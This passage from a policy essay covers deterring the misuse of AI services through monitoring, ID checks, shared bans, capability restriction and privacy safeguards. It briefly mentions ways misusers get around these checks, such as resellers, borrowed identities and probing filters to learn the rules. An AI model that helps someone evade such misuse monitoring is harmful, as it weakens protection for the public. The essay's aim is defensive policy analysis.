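Tasks soon move from one group to the other. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by late October, the newer GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The two tests used different browsers and methods, so comparing them doesn't measure the progress made in three months. But they suggest that a deterrent based on closed models lasts months rather than years for any given task.

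A patient attacker can wait. The September 11 plotters prepared for years, so a seven-month delay would probably not have stopped them. Waiting is riskier for someone who wants to exploit a particular software flaw, because the software's owner may fix it in the meantime. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is a better account of its value than lasting deterrence.

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. In biology, an attacker with an unmonitored model may still need to order DNA, so a supplier can deter him even if an AI developer can't. A cyberattack may need only a computer and a network connection.

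### Identity checks and shared bans

The formula suggests that a developer with good detection should work on identification. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some consumer users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* adds that the checks apply to "a few use cases" that the company hasn't specified.

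An identity check makes each retry more expensive and raises i. Phone-verification prices, which give a rough idea of the added expense, are about 32 times as high in Australia as in Britain and about 49 times as high in Japan, but still below $5. A check that matches a live face to a passport should be harder to beat, though a determined group can borrow or buy a real person's identity. Attackers can also buy access through a reseller, because the check identifies only the person who opened the account. Identifying the reseller may still be useful if the police can reach him and he has more to lose than his customers.

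Checking everyone would be expensive. IFP cites a study of DNA customers in which checking someone's legitimacy cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. At $1.18 each, checking 100 million users of an AI service would cost $118 million, while checking the 1 per cent who ask for sensitive capabilities would cost about $1.2 million. A simple ID check should be cheaper than these reviews, which look at publications and employers, but it reveals less about whether the person has a good reason to ask.

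Identifying a misuser at one company is of limited use if he can go to another. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) makes this the main argument for a central reporting system. Suppose that four companies offer equally useful models, and that each detects 95 per cent of attempts and identifies 10 per cent of the people it detects. If the only penalty is a ban from the company that identifies him, a misuser who keeps trying has an 82 per cent chance of succeeding before all four ban him. If the companies share their bans, the first identification bars him from all four, and his chance of success falls to 34 per cent.

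Sharing works much less well without identities, because knowing a banned email address doesn't help a company stop someone who has already opened another. Companies can still share other clues. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and it confirmed some of the copying campaigns with help from partners who had seen the same activity on their own services.

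IFP proposes going further in biology, with a credential that researchers would earn once and then use with both DNA suppliers and AI services. This would spare honest researchers repeated checks. Dishonest researchers would have more to lose, because misusing a chatbot could also lose them access to DNA suppliers. Linking the two services would also make mistakes more serious, so any such system would need a quick way to appeal.

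None of these measures affects a user who has downloaded a model. They are worth most for capabilities that only closed models have.

### Restricting capabilities and choosing what to publish

A developer can also offer a dangerous capability only to people it has vetted. This is deterrence by denial, so it works even on someone who doesn't care about punishment. It also makes attackers easier to identify, because the developer knows the name of everyone who has the capability.

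Restriction does make open-weight models relatively more attractive. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore find the restricted model only slightly better than a downloaded one, or even worse. But if the restriction holds, he has to settle for the downloaded model, which is weaker than the American models without safeguards and may fail at the hardest tasks. For capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, restriction is therefore sounder than relying on the fear of a ban.

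For everything else, developers can keep stating publicly that they monitor use without revealing the rules, although users can learn some of the rules by probing the filters. A developer could hide more by delaying some bans so that users can't tell which request caused them, but it would have to block truly dangerous answers immediately.

A company does better to publicise the consequences of misuse. A user who reads that the company links accounts, shares bans and reports threats to the police has reason to raise his estimate of L. Publishing the exact threshold for a report is riskier. OpenAI has relaxed its criteria because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a date in a conversation. If it had published a rule requiring all three, a careful user would have known what to leave out.

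Lawful users, however, have a fair claim to know what could get them reported. One compromise is to publish the kinds of danger that lead to a report and let an independent body inspect the detailed thresholds.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank or an airline. De Mello Barreto notes that American courts have long given people little protection for records they hand to a company, but have become more protective of digital data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to records of a mobile phone's location. Courts applying that decision ask how revealing the data are, how much they cover and whether people can avoid creating them. Conversations with AI are highly revealing, so he thinks a law requiring blanket monitoring of them might be unconstitutional.

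Identity checks add a further risk by linking those conversations to a user's passport and face. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports concern about the concentration of identity data among a few vendors, and notes that Anthropic hasn't said how many users will face a check. This leaves attackers unsure whether they will be checked, but it also prevents everyone else from judging whether the checks are proportionate.

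Anthropic replies that an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the documents, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as for an appeal, and doesn't train models on them. These are sensible limits on Anthropic's use of the data, but a breach at Persona could still expose the documents, and the limits won't reassure someone who is afraid to ask an embarrassing question under his own name.

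False alarms are a bigger problem when dangerous users are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million users are dangerous, and a classifier flags 95 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 95 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Automatically reporting or banning every flagged user across the industry would be indefensible. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but only by reading the conversations of thousands of innocent people.

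De Mello Barreto proposes limiting monitoring to a few catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Software would look only for signs of these risks, and companies would delete records after a fixed period. The police would need legal authority to see the records and could not use them for lesser crimes. Independent boards would watch for use beyond these limits, and people whose data were misused could sue. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, adds that companies can study broad patterns of misuse without having staff read individual users' data.

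Such limits would only slightly reduce deterrence of the worst attacks, because the monitoring would still cover them, but would do more to reduce deterrence of fraud, propaganda and ordinary hacking, which make up much of the misuse that developers report.

American law already offers two approaches. Online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find, but they don't have to look for it, and courts have upheld the rule partly for that reason. Banks must keep records of their customers and report large transactions, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1974. De Mello Barreto warns that a duty only to report could discourage AI companies from looking, since they would have to report only what they found. They might even move to AI models that run on the user's own device, where they could see nothing. A duty to keep records avoids part of that problem but intrudes on many more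 innocent people.
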